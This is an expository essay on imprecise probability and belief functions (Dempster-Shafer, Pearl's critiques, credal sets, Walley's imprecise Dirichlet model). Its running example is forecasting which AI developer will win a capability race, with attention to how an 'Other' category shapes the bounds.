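The calculation depends on the number of answers in the frame. If the forecaster replaces Other with ten named firms, the frame has thirteen answers, so A gets a thirteenth of the last mass and its total falls to 0.49.

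| Answer | Betting probability with four answers | With Other split into ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Other, in total | 0.06 | 0.19 |

(The last column adds up to 0.99 because of rounding.) Splitting the outsiders into ten firms triples their combined probability, though she has learned nothing about them. If A's $1 ticket costs 52 cents, she should buy it when the list has four answers and refuse it when the list has thirteen. The split doesn't change Belief or Plausibility, so A stays at 0.35 to 0.85 and the ten firms together stay at 0 to 0.25.

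Equal division applies the principle of indifference only to the part of the evidence that doesn't distinguish between answers. The ten outside firms could therefore receive at most 0.25 of the mass, whereas equal shares for all thirteen answers would have given them 77%. But the probabilities still depend on which answers the forecaster lists. Choosing her frame before betting and keeping to it would make her prices consistent, but it wouldn't make them better supported.

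Shafer rejects the pignistic level altogether. He thinks people shouldn't pretend to have knowledge just to make their decisions look tidier.

### Pearl's criticisms and Shafer's replies

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, describes Belief as a *probability of provability*, the chance that the evidence is enough to prove an answer, and argues that this is often the wrong quantity to use. Someone repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty. Likewise, a government preparing for an AI race presumably cares more about whether lab C will win than about whether the evidence could prove that it will. Shafer replied that Pearl assumes a probability of truth is available, when sometimes there is no convincing way to construct one.

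Pearl's next criticism is that Dempster's rule can produce precision that the evidence doesn't support. He uses a puzzle about three prisoners, which also works with labs. Suppose only A, B and C can win, each with a probability of 1/3. Someone who knows the winner agrees to name one loser other than A, and he names C. If B wins, he had to name C. If A wins, he could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would have chosen.

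Let *x* be the chance that he names C when A is the winner. The probability that A wins, given his answer, is *x* / (1 + *x*), which could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule eliminates C and gives A exactly 1/2, with no gap between Belief and Plausibility. It would also have given A 1/2 if he had named B, so A's Belief would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever he said.

Shafer answered that the rule doesn't apply here. It requires that nothing systematically biases how the pieces of evidence interact, but the informant always chooses a statement that spares A. Ordinary Bayesian conditioning on "C loses" also gives 1/2, and is mistaken for the same reason. Shafer's answer is good, but the condition is difficult for forecasters to check, because companies choose what to announce about their own progress and leakers choose what to leak.

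Pearl described a related puzzle that doesn't depend on how the rule treats conflict. Mary has made a sandwich, either ham or turkey, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter doesn't know which it is and will guess by tossing a coin. Paul's probability of winning is 1/2, but his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees it. If Mary tells Paul what the sandwich is, one side of the coin does guarantee a win, so his Belief rises to 1/2 whether she says ham or turkey. Pearl argued that anyone who acted on Belief could waste money on information whose effect they already knew.

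Pearl's principle is that if two opposite pieces of news would lead to two different degrees of belief, the present degree should lie between them. Shafer found this persuasive only when someone is certain to learn one of the two. He also pointed out that sets of probabilities can violate the principle, just as belief functions can. Dilation, as in the insider's coin toss, is an example. But this reply doesn't help Paul decide whether to pay Mary for information.

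Pearl also showed that belief functions cannot represent some simple states of knowledge, such as knowing only that each of three possible winners has at most an even chance. Giving each one a range of exactly 0 to 1/2 would require a mass of 1/2 on every pair. The three pairs would then total 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

The invented race has the same problem with the ranges 0.30–0.50 for A, 0.15–0.30 for B, 0.10–0.20 for C and 0.05–0.25 for Other. The lower ends would be the masses on single actors, which leaves 0.40 for groups. A group's mass widens the range of each of its members, and every group has at least two, so the 0.40 would widen the four ranges by a total of at least 0.80. Their widths total only 0.65. The ranges are coherent, but no belief function matches them. Shafer accepted that sets of distributions are more general, but replied that the extra generality isn't always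 necessary and makes calculation harder.

Belief functions also handle conditional statements poorly. Suppose an analyst thinks an American lab would win with a probability of 0.90 if export controls on chips continue, and 0.70 if they end. She should give an American winner a probability of at least 0.70 even if she knows nothing about the future of the controls. Pearl found that the usual way of encoding such rules as belief functions multiplies the two numbers and gives a Belief of only 0.63. This is a serious drawback for forecasting because experts often think in conditional statements.

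Pearl thought belief functions were a rich language for describing evidence, and close to how people summarise what they have observed. Someone who says "I'm 20% sure that A is ahead" usually means to offer some support for A, which a mass of 0.20 on A captures. But Pearl thought a forecaster who already has a probability for each actor could use the evidence more simply, by multiplying each probability by that actor's Plausibility and rescaling the results.

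| Answer | Starting probability | Plausibility from the document | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.340 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.195 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.08 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

Dempster's rule gives the same result when one of the two bodies of evidence is an ordinary probability distribution. The starting forecast then determines how A and B share the contractor's mass, so it doesn't have to be divided equally. Splitting Other into ten firms doesn't change its total either, provided that their starting probabilities still add to 0.10. For anyone who can justify the starting probabilities, this is a better way to reach a single forecast than the pignistic transform. Shafer's case for belief functions is that often nobody can justify such probabilities. Of the four used here, the 10% for Other is probably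 the hardest to defend.

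## How an "Other" category changes the bounds

Other's probability is very hard to defend, but leaving Other off the list changes the meaning of all the remaining numbers. With ranges, it can also make a vague forecast look exact.

### Forecasts that assume a listed lab wins

Suppose someone asks an analyst to divide 100% among labs A, B and C, and she answers 44%, 33% and 22% (four, three and two ninths). If she thinks no outsider can win, 44% is her *unconditional* probability for A. But she may have ignored outsiders only because nobody asked about them. In that case, 44% is *conditional* on a listed lab winning, and converting it requires a probability for Other:

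P(A is first) = P(A is first, given that a listed lab is) × (1 − P(Other))

Her answers are compatible with very different unconditional forecasts.

| Other | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 33% | 22% |
| 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 25% | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 22% | 17% | 11% |

A is a third more likely to win than B in every row, so the confusion doesn't affect which listed lab is ahead. It matters when people use the individual probabilities. If the analyst would give Other 10%, A's $1 ticket is worth 40 cents by her estimate, and a trader who pays 42 cents, thinking it is worth 44, overpays by 2 cents. The ticket would be worth 44 cents only if the seller refunded it when an outsider won. Similarly, an official who adds up the figures for A and B would report a 78% chance that one of them wins, when the analyst's estimate is 70%.

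Comparing forecasts from sites that list different candidates requires the same correction. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave Alphabet 33.1% and Other 10.5%. Removing Other and rescaling the rest to total 100% would raise Alphabet to 37.0%, even if no forecaster's view had changed.

Converting the analyst's answers requires asking her about Other because, as Smets points out, infinitely many distributions over a full list agree with the same conditional probabilities on part of it. One could choose the distribution that spreads probability as evenly as possible, but he notes that this has all the weaknesses of the principle of indifference.

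He also describes what can go wrong when two sources have different incomplete lists. One sensor can recognise only airplanes and helicopters, and another only helicopters and rockets. The airplane sensor gives "airplane" a mass of 0.6, "helicopter" 0.1 and "either" 0.3. The rocket sensor gives "helicopter" 0.7, "rocket" 0.2 and "either" 0.1. If both lists were complete, the object would have to be a helicopter, because that is the only answer they share. But the airplane sensor can recognise helicopters and gave "helicopter" little support, so the rocket sensor may well have picked "helicopter" because it has no category for airplanes. A method that allows for the gaps in both lists gives betting probabilities of 0.455 for an airplane, 0.355 for a rocket and 0.19 for a helicopter. Combining forecasts from two analysts could cause the same mistake, favouring lab B because it is the only lab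 they both cover.

### Deleting Other from a set of ranges

In the invented race, the forecaster's ranges are 0.30–0.50 for A, 0.15–0.30 for B, 0.10–0.20 for C and 0.05–0.25 for Other. Suppose an editor simplifies her chart by deleting Other and keeping the remaining ranges. The probabilities for A, B and C must now add up to 1, and because their upper ends add up to exactly 1, each lab must be at its upper end. The deletion has reduced the ranges to a single forecast of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, though nobody has any new evidence.

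The correct way to remove Other is to take each forecast in the credal set and divide the listed labs' probabilities by their total. A's share is lowest when A has 0.30 and B and C have 0.50 between them, which leaves 0.20 for Other:

0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

It is highest when A has 0.50 and B and C have 0.25 between them, which leaves 0.25 for Other:

0.50 / 0.75 = 0.667

| Lab | Original range | Other deleted, ranges kept | Correct range, given that a listed lab wins |
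|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30–0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375–0.667 |
| B | 0.15–0.30 | 0.30 | 0.176–0.400 |
| C | 0.10–0.20 | 0.20 | 0.111–0.267 |

A's correct conditional range is wider than its original range because the listed labs' total probability is uncertain. The editor's forecast is one of many that fit the correct ranges, and the evidence doesn't favour it over the others.

The difference is large enough to affect bets. The forecaster would originally have paid at most 30 cents for A's ticket, but the edited chart implies she would pay 50. Even if the ticket were refunded when an outsider won, she would pay at most 37.5 cents.

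The upper ends happen to add up to exactly 1 here, but deleting Other causes trouble with other numbers too. If C's upper end were 0.15, the upper ends would add up to 0.95, so no probabilities within the three labs' ranges could add up to 1. If the upper ends were 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25, the forecast would still be somewhat imprecise, but A's lower end would rise from 0.30 to 0.40.

### How Other's upper bound limits A's lower bound

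A's lower end rises because a forecast that limits every rival's chances also guarantees A a minimum. Whatever the rivals can't have must go to A:

A's implied lower bound = 1 − (B's upper bound + C's upper bound + Other's upper bound)

If B is at most 0.30 and C is at most 0.20, A's implied lower bound is 0.50 minus Other's upper bound. Each percentage point added to Other's upper bound therefore lowers A's bound by one point, until it reaches zero.

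| Other's upper bound | A's implied lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 or more | 0 |

The forecaster's lower bound for A is 0.30, above the 0.25 implied by the limits on its rivals, so she must have direct evidence for A, such as its test results. If she had only argued that B and C were too far behind to have much chance, her lower bound for A would depend entirely on how sure she was that outsiders had little chance either.

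### Four places to put the unassigned mass

With belief functions, the forecaster can leave part of her evidence unassigned, but she still has to choose which set of answers it goes to. Suppose she has put a mass of 0.4 on A and 0.2 on B. She could put the remaining 0.4 on Other, on the whole frame, on the set of listed labs, or on the empty set. (Smets's version of the theory allows mass on the empty set, while Shafer's does not.)

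| Where the 0.4 goes | A: Belief to Plausibility | Other: Belief to Plausibility | Betting probability of A | What this claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.4–0.4 | 0.4–0.4 | 0.40 | This evidence shows that an outsider will win |
| Whole frame | 0.4–0.8 | 0–0.4 | 0.50 | This evidence leaves every answer open |
| A, B or C | 0.4–0.8 | 0–0 | 0.53 | This evidence shows that a listed lab will win, but not which |
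| Empty set | 0.4–0.4 | 0–0 | 0.67 | The winner is missing from the list, or the evidence contradicts itself |

The betting probabilities, computed with Smets's pignistic transform, range from 0.40 to 0.67 even though every row has the same direct evidence for A and B.

The 0.4 represents the forecaster's ignorance about who will win, so it belongs on the full set of candidates, including Other. Many people would probably put it on Other alone, because "Other" sounds like the natural place for whatever they don't know. But Other means that someone not on the list will win, so putting the 0.4 there treats a lack of evidence as evidence for outsiders and against every listed lab. Outsiders then get as much Belief as lab A, and A's Plausibility falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

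*A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Lawrence, Murph and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these claims by reporting three numbers: the probability for a statement, the probability against it, and a remainder that Dempster called "don't know". For the statement "A will win", putting the 0.4 on the whole frame gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Putting it on Other moves it from "don't know" to the probability against, giving (0.4, 0.6, 0).

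This choice also affects what she can learn later. Suppose a new, independent report puts a mass of 0.5 on lab C and 0.5 on the whole frame. If her unassigned 0.4 was on the whole frame, Dempster's rule raises C's Belief from 0 to 0.29. If it was on Other, C's Belief stays at 0 because its Plausibility was already 0. Similarly, if she had put the 0.4 on the listed labs, a report that put 0.5 on Other would have no effect. With the 0.4 on the whole frame, that report would raise Other's Belief to 0.29.

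Any of the first three rows can be right if the evidence supports it. A forecaster who finds that outsiders often win such races has a reason to put some mass on Other. One who knows that only A, B and C have enough computing power has a reason to put mass on the three together. A forecaster can also split the 0.4, putting 0.05 on Other, 0.10 on A, B and C together, and 0.25 on the whole frame. A's range would then be 0.4 to 0.75 and Other's 0.05 to 0.30.

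### Open and closed frames

Assigning evidence about a winner to the empty set, which contains no answers, makes sense only if the list of possible winners might be incomplete. In *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, Martin (2017) distinguishes a *closed world*, in which the list must contain the true answer and the empty set gets no mass, from an *open world*, in which the empty set can get some.

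Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, explains the open version as a result of people's limited understanding. A person can list only the possibilities she can conceive of at the time, and she implicitly assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the list contains the truth. The mass on the empty set is what the missing possibilities would have received if she had thought of them. This mass doesn't count towards the Belief or Plausibility of anything on the list, so the Belief that *some* listed answer is true is only 0.6 in the table's last row. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (2023) builds on this idea to represent *radical uncertainty*, where decision-makers may not have thought of everything that could happen.

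Wilson (2013) argues in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* that open frames are unnecessary, because one can always add an answer that is true exactly when all the others are false. In the invented race, Other is that answer. If Other covers everyone except A, B and C, including entrants that do not exist yet, no possible winner is missing, and the empty set can represent only contradictions in the evidence.

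Contradictions are a problem for the open-world reading even without an Other category, because Smets also uses the empty set to record conflict between sources. Suppose two independent experts each put 0.4 on A, 0.2 on B and 0.4 on the whole frame. Their opinions are identical, but combining them without rescaling produces some conflict, because A from one expert meets B from the other:

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16

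Mass on the empty set is a poor measure of support for an actor missing from the list. If it were read that way, two experts who agreed completely would have given 16% support to an actor neither of them mentioned, and a third expert with the same opinion would raise it to 34%. In Zadeh's example, the missing actor would get 99.99%, although both experts were almost sure that a listed lab would win. Martin notes that combining identical opinions generally puts mass on the empty set, so this mass isn't a good measure of disagreement either.

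*Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) rejects the open-world reading for a similar reason. It treats the mass as a sign that some experts were wrong, and objects that in an open world an expert can't be wrong even when new information contradicts him. *Generalized Evidence Theory* (2014) keeps the open world but redefines the symbol for the empty set to stand for propositions outside the list, which is very close to adding Other.

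Rescaling the masses in an open frame also removes the mass reserved for a missing actor. *About Updating* (2013) assigns the version of Dempster's conditioning rule without rescaling to the open world and the version with rescaling to the closed world. If the forecaster rescales the last row of the table, A's mass rises from 0.4 to 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 and B's from 0.2 to 0.33. This treats forecasts that are conditional on a listed lab winning as unconditional. Smets's betting formula includes this step, so a forecaster who reserved 0.4 for a missing actor would still value A's $1 ticket at 67 cents. Keeping Other on a closed list avoids this because any mass assigned to Other stays there when the forecaster bets.

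### Forecasting the winner's country

An official may care less about which lab wins than about whether the winner is American. The forecaster's range for "A or B" is 0.55 to 0.80, but Other contains American start-ups as well as companies and governments in other countries. The probability of an American winner is lowest if no outsider that could win is American. It then equals the lowest probability of "A or B":

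1 − 0.20 − 0.25 = 0.55

It is highest if every such outsider is American, because lab C is then the only rival from another country:

1 − 0.10 = 0.90

The range for an American winner is therefore 0.55 to 0.90. The range for a Chinese winner is 0.10 to 0.45, even though lab C's probability is at most 0.20, because the outsiders might all be Chinese. The range for a winner from any other country is 0 to 0.25.

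Single probabilities tend to hide this problem. With the forecast (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), the probability of an American winner is between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on how much of Other's 0.10 belongs to American developers. Anyone who reports it as 0.70 is assuming, perhaps by accident, that American developers in Other have no chance of winning.

Splitting Other by nationality could make the range much narrower. Suppose that after studying the outsiders, the forecaster gives American ones 0.03 to 0.15 and foreign ones 0.02 to 0.10. The total for Other is still 0.05 to 0.25. The probability of a non-American winner is now at most C's 0.20 plus the foreign outsiders' 0.10, so the lower bound for an American winner rises to 0.70. The upper bound falls slightly, to 1 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.88, after subtracting the lower bounds for C and the foreign outsiders.

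| | American winner | Non-American winner |
|---|---|---|
| Other left whole | 0.55–0.90 | 0.10–0.45 |
| Other split, with evidence about nationality | 0.70–0.88 | 0.12–0.30 |
| Other split, with no such evidence | 0.55–0.90 | 0.10–0.45 |

The last row shows that the labels alone add nothing. Most of the gain comes from the upper bound for foreign outsiders, so a forecaster with little time could estimate only that. If that bound is no higher than Other's limit of 0.25, the lower bound for an American winner is 0.80 minus that bound.

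The same translation from labs to countries works for belief functions. It uses a longer list that keeps A, B and C but splits Other into American outsiders, Chinese outsiders and outsiders elsewhere. Cuzzolin defines the two steps. A *refining* replaces each answer on the shorter list with its parts on the longer one. An *outer reduction* then replaces a set on the longer list with every country that overlaps it. Mass on A becomes mass on the United States, and mass on Other becomes mass on "the United States, China or elsewhere", which leaves the country completely open.

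If the forecaster puts 0.4 on A, 0.2 on B and the remaining 0.4 on either Other or the whole frame, an American winner has a Belief of 0.6 and a Plausibility of 1. Choosing between Other and the whole frame made a large difference to lab A's range, but it doesn't change the range for the country because the forecaster doesn't know where the outsiders are from.

### A test for honest bounds

*Honest bounds* are no tighter than the evidence supports, for unlisted as well as listed actors. A reader can test a set of bounds by checking two things:

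1. The bounds still hold after someone splits Other into named actors and a smaller remainder.
2. The forecaster has given a reason for Other's upper bound.

The splitting requirement is a modest version of an idea from statistics. In *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, Walley considers predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag with unknown contents. Someone who doesn't know which colours are possible can't list them all, so Walley proposes that conclusions drawn from the marbles seen so far should not depend on which list one uses. In *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) discuss a similar *embedding principle* for people who have no data yet. It requires the probability of an event to stay the same when someone splits or merges the other possibilities.

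Equal shares fail, since A's share falls whenever the list gets longer. Belief and Plausibility pass if the forecaster moves each mass to the corresponding set on the longer list. Mass on the whole frame stays on the whole frame, however many names it contains. Lawrence and colleagues likewise designed their statistical model so that splitting or pooling categories doesn't change the conclusions.

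Ranges pass this test only if the forecaster splits Other carefully. Suppose she names ten outside firms, decides that none has more than a 1% chance, and removes Other because she has "unpacked" it. The outsiders' combined upper bound falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and A's lower bound rises from 0.30 to 0.40. She has learned nothing about A and has only assumed that no other outsider could be first. To avoid this, she should keep a category for everyone else and cap the combined probability of that category and the ten firms at 0.25.

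She could also make the bounds too loose. If she gave each of the ten firms up to 0.05 but forgot the overall limit of 0.25, the outsiders' total probability could reach 0.45, the most that the lower ends for A, B and C allow. The lower bound for "A or B" would then fall from 0.55 to 0.45. That would be right if she no longer had any reason for the overall limit, but naming the firms doesn't remove a reason she already had.

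Forecasters need to give a reason for their bounds, because bounds that stay the same when Other is split can still be unjustified. A forecaster could limit Other to 0.01, divide that among a hundred names and keep every other range the same, but her bounds might be far too tight. A record of how often outsiders won similar races would be a reason for a limit, and so would evidence about who can obtain enough chips. Listing Other as one of four answers is not a reason to give it 0.25. The editor's chart also fails this requirement, because deleting Other sets its upper bound to zero without explanation.

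### When nobody can justify a limit on Other

A critic might reply that no reason could justify the limit, because nobody can observe actors who don't exist yet. The range for Other should then run from 0 to 1. If Other could have all the probability, the lower bound for every listed lab would be zero, and the forecast would be almost useless.

Some mathematical results support this worry. As Piatti and colleagues explain, Walley proved that if a forecaster must treat all answers alike and satisfy the embedding principle, her only coherent bounds are vacuous, so she could never learn from data. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* reaches a similar conclusion about methods of reasoning. If a method ignores irrelevant information and never depends on how the possibilities are described, it supports few conclusions beyond those that follow logically from the evidence.

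However, the test for honest bounds requires only that they stay stable when someone splits Other. It doesn't require the forecaster to treat lab A like a start-up she has never heard of, because she has evidence about A. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* recommends a compromise of this kind, in which conclusions have to survive only a restricted set of changes in description.

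A forecaster can also start with almost no opinion and still learn from data. Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* uses a large set of starting distributions that together give every answer a range of 0 to 1. If an answer has been true *n* times in *N* cases, its new range is:

*n* / (*N* + *s*) to (*n* + *s*) / (*N* + *s*)

She chooses the number *s* in advance, and a larger *s* makes the range narrow more slowly. If outsiders won ten of forty comparable races and *s* is 2, the range for Other is 10/42 to 12/42, or 24% to 29%. The formula doesn't include the number of names within Other, so splitting Other into more names doesn't change its range. *Learning from multinomial data*, by Coolen and Augustin, presents another model that gives lower and upper probabilities without assuming how many categories exist.

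These models don't fully resolve the critic's objection. They rely on the forty races resembling the AI race, which is open to doubt. Piatti and colleagues also show that learning can fail if the observations might be wrong. If there is even a tiny probability that a historian misclassified a winner as an outsider, a model that allows for this error may not narrow the range at all. In practice, forecasters usually have to start with somewhat stronger opinions about outsiders, and they should state them.

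A forecaster can draw some useful conclusions even with no limit on the probability of Other. Suppose she knows only that A is one and a half times as likely to win as B and twice as likely as C. If outsiders have no chance, A's probability is 46%, and any chance for outsiders lowers it, so A's range is 0 to 46%. She can still say that A is the favourite among the listed labs and that a $1 ticket on A is too expensive at 50 cents.

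Wide bounds can settle larger decisions too. Suppose a government programme would save $100 million if an American developer is first and nothing otherwise. If the programme costs $50 million, it is worth funding when the probability of an American winner is above 50%. The range of 0.55 to 0.90 is enough to justify it, so there is no need to study the nationalities of the developers in Other. At $65 million, that range doesn't settle the decision, but the range of 0.70 to 0.88 does, so splitting Other would be worth the effort. At $80 million, neither range settles it, and the government would need better evidence or a rule for deciding without it.

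## Estimating the chance of an actor nobody has listed

In the invented race, the upper bound of 0.25 for Other limits what the forecaster can claim about every listed lab, so she needs a reason for that figure. Intuition is a poor guide, since people tend to give a catch-all too little probability. She can do better by splitting Other into small developers she can look up and developers that don't exist yet, because the evidence about the two groups is very different.

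### Outsiders that already exist

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its table of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, 162.5. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer seven points below the leader is roughly six months behind.

| Developer | Best score | Months behind the leader |
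|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 1 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 6 |
| Z.ai | 152.0 | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | 150.2 | 11 |
| Mistral | 142.5 | 17 |

More than twenty developers in the full table have never had the top score. If a question listed only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a forecaster could check the rest one at a time and would find several only months behind. The Chinese company Moonshot scores slightly higher than Google, which has held the record twice, though the margins of error overlap. Epoch AI cautions that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. Those developers may therefore be further behind the leaders than their scores indicate.

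She can't count every existing actor this way. The index ranks a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, so a government laboratory that published nothing would not appear. To count that laboratory, she would need indirect evidence, such as large purchases of chips.

### Outsiders that don't exist yet

Forecasters can't look up a company that doesn't exist yet, but a new company needs time to hire staff, obtain chips and train models. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. Its two Inkling models entered Epoch's table seventeen months later, in July 2026, and the better one was about twelve points below the record. xAI, which started in 2023, got much closer. In July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 146.9 when the record was 147.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

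Suppose the forecaster concludes that a company founded from now on would need at least eighteen months to win, and that the invented race has a two-year deadline. She forecasts that the milestone will be reached at a constant rate of 0.75 a year, which already allows for newcomers. There is then a 78% chance that someone reaches it within two years, and a 10% chance that this happens in the last six months. So if someone reaches the milestone by the deadline, there is about a 13% chance that it happens late enough for a new company to win.

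New companies can't have more than that 13%, even if they win every late race. Suppose also that ten small existing labs, at 0.01 a year each, win their share of the earlier races, which is 0.10/0.75, or 13%. The most that Other can have is then:

0.131 + 0.869 × 0.133 = 0.247

This gives her a reason for the upper bound of 0.25, and a critic can see which assumptions to challenge. If newcomers need only twelve months, the limit rises to 0.41. The argument also depends heavily on the deadline. If the race is slower, at 0.20 a year, and the deadline is ten years away, 70% of the races that finish before the deadline would finish late enough for a new company to win, so she would need another reason for a low limit.

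### Why "none of the above" is hard to update

To revise her probability for Other with Bayes' rule when news arrives, she needs the *likelihood* of the news under each answer, meaning the chance of seeing it if that answer were true. She can estimate this for lab A because she knows something about its staff, chips and past results. But Other might be a start-up with a new method or a ministry with a huge budget, so "somebody else will win" doesn't predict anything definite.

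Philosophers of science have the same difficulty with theories. In 1970, Abner Shimony described scientists as choosing from a limited set of seriously proposed hypotheses. The *catch-all hypothesis* is that all of them are false. General relativity predicts how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, but the catch-all hypothesis doesn't predict any particular angle.

Suppose an anonymous system beats every known model on a difficult benchmark. The forecaster had given probabilities of 0.40 to A, 0.30 to B, 0.20 to C and 0.10 to Other. She thinks the chance of this result was 10% if A wins the race, and 5% if B or C does. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood gives 0.040 for A, 0.015 for B and 0.010 for C. Other's product is 0.10 times a likelihood she doesn't know. Dividing each product by the total of all four gives the new probabilities.

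| Likelihood of the result if Other wins | New probability of A | New probability of Other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 53% | 13% |
| 0.50 | 35% | 43% |
| 1 | 24% | 61% |

Depending on one unsupported guess, A is either the clear favourite or well behind the outsiders.

She can narrow this range by considering Other's members separately. Other's likelihood is the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by their chances of winning. Suppose 0.06 of Other's 0.10 belongs to small labs that she has studied, and she thinks there was a 20% chance of seeing the result if one of them is going to win. Multiplying 0.06 by 20% gives 0.012. The likelihood for the remaining 0.04 is unknown, so Other's total product is between 0.012 and 0.052. Its new probability is therefore between 16% and 44%, which is still a wide range but much narrower than 0 to 61%.

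Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, proposed avoiding the problem by comparing only the named hypotheses with each other. Whatever she assumes about Other, A's product is 0.040 and B's is 0.015, so A is 2.7 times as likely to win as B. That ratio is enough to choose between equally priced tickets on A and B, but not to judge whether A's ticket is worth 40 cents or whether the government should worry about outsiders.

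Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, keep the catch-all but describe it with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. They call this *open-minded Bayesianism* because it drops the usual assumption that the true hypothesis is already under consideration. In the benchmark example, a forecaster who allowed every likelihood from 0 to 1 for Other would report 24% to 62% for A. With evidence that limited the likelihood, she could report a narrower range.

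Kyle Stanford has argued that catch-alls often turn out to be true in science, though nothing said so far implies this. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, and their successors have replaced it with one that explained the same evidence but that the earlier scientists had never thought of. His examples include nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too. Critics reply that modern science has far more people looking for alternatives, so past failures to think of them may be a poor guide to the present.

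This problem is probably less serious for lists of AI developers than for lists of theories, because few organisations can afford to train the largest models and it is easy to think of another company with a lot of chips. Stanford's worry is more serious if the milestone depends on a method nobody has thought of, since a forecaster then has little idea what kind of organisation would find it.

### Three estimates from past leaders

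She can also look at who has led in the past. If the same few developers keep taking the lead from each other, a newcomer seems less likely to lead next than if each change had brought in a company that had never led before.

From GPT-4 in March 2023 onward, eighteen models in Epoch's September table set a record by beating every earlier score. This count includes GPT-4 and considers only the best model released on any one day. OpenAI made thirteen of the eighteen, Anthropic three and Google two. A forecaster can use these records to estimate the chance that the next record will come from a *new leader*, a developer that has never held the record.

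The oldest method is Laplace's *rule of succession*. If something has happened *n* times in *N* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at:

(*n* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

Since none of the eighteen records came from outside the three companies, the rule gives a 1/20, or 5%, chance of a new leader. Laplace derived the rule by assuming that every value of this chance, *x*, from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The probability of seeing no new leader in eighteen records is (1 − *x*)^18. The average of *x*, weighted by that probability, is 1/20.

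The rule avoids a zero probability, but its estimates depend on how the answers are listed. With *k* possible answers, the denominator is *N* + *k*. If the answers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Other, then Other gets 1/22, or about 5%. If the forecaster instead lists twenty other developers by name, each gets 1/41, and together they get 49%. Equal shares have the same weakness, though here the data reduce it.

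*Good–Turing estimation*, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during their wartime codebreaking, doesn't need a list. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once:

number of types seen once / *N*

Suppose a biologist has caught a hundred butterflies, and five of them are the only ones of their species in her collection. If she picked one of the hundred at random and treated it as her latest catch, there would be a 5% chance that none of the other ninety-nine belonged to its species. She can therefore estimate that her next catch has about a 5% chance of being a new species.

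In Epoch's table, no developer has exactly one record, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of a new leader is zero. This doesn't show that a new leader is impossible. The method works well with thousands of butterflies or words, but with only eighteen records the estimate can only be a multiple of 1/18. It would also have failed in early 2025, when the table had seven records, five by OpenAI and two by Anthropic. The estimate was zero then too, but Google set the next record in March 2025.

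Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model gives a range instead, from *n* / (*N* + *s*) to (*n* + *s*) / (*N* + *s*). One can think of *s* as a number of imaginary extra observations. The lower end assumes that none of them went to the answer in question, and the upper end assumes that all of them did. Walley suggested setting *s* to 1 or 2. With *s* = 2, the ranges for the next record are:

| Developer | Records | Range |
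|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 65–75% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 15–25% |
| Google | 2 | 10–20% |
| Any new leader | 0 | 0–10% |

With *s* = 1, the upper end for a new leader falls to 5%. Unlike Laplace's estimate, the range stays the same if she names the other developers. Before Google's first record, the model's range for a new leader would have been 0 to 22%, which looks reasonable in hindsight.

However, the lower end of the range for anyone who has never held the record is always zero. The forecaster in the invented race gives Other at least 0.05, which she can't justify with this model. She would need positive evidence about particular outsiders, such as their distance from the leader.

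### Why records are weak evidence

All three methods assume that the observations are like independent draws from the same bag, but AI records aren't independent. Between December 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI set four records in a row, with GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. It made these models with much of the same staff, hardware and research, so the four records are hardly separate tests of whether an outsider could take the lead.

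Companies also affect the number of records by choosing when to release models. A lab that releases every small improvement will set more records than one that waits for a big step. GPT-5 Pro's 0.3-point gain over GPT-5 counts as one record, and so does o1's 6-point advance. Rivals' releases can also come close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other.

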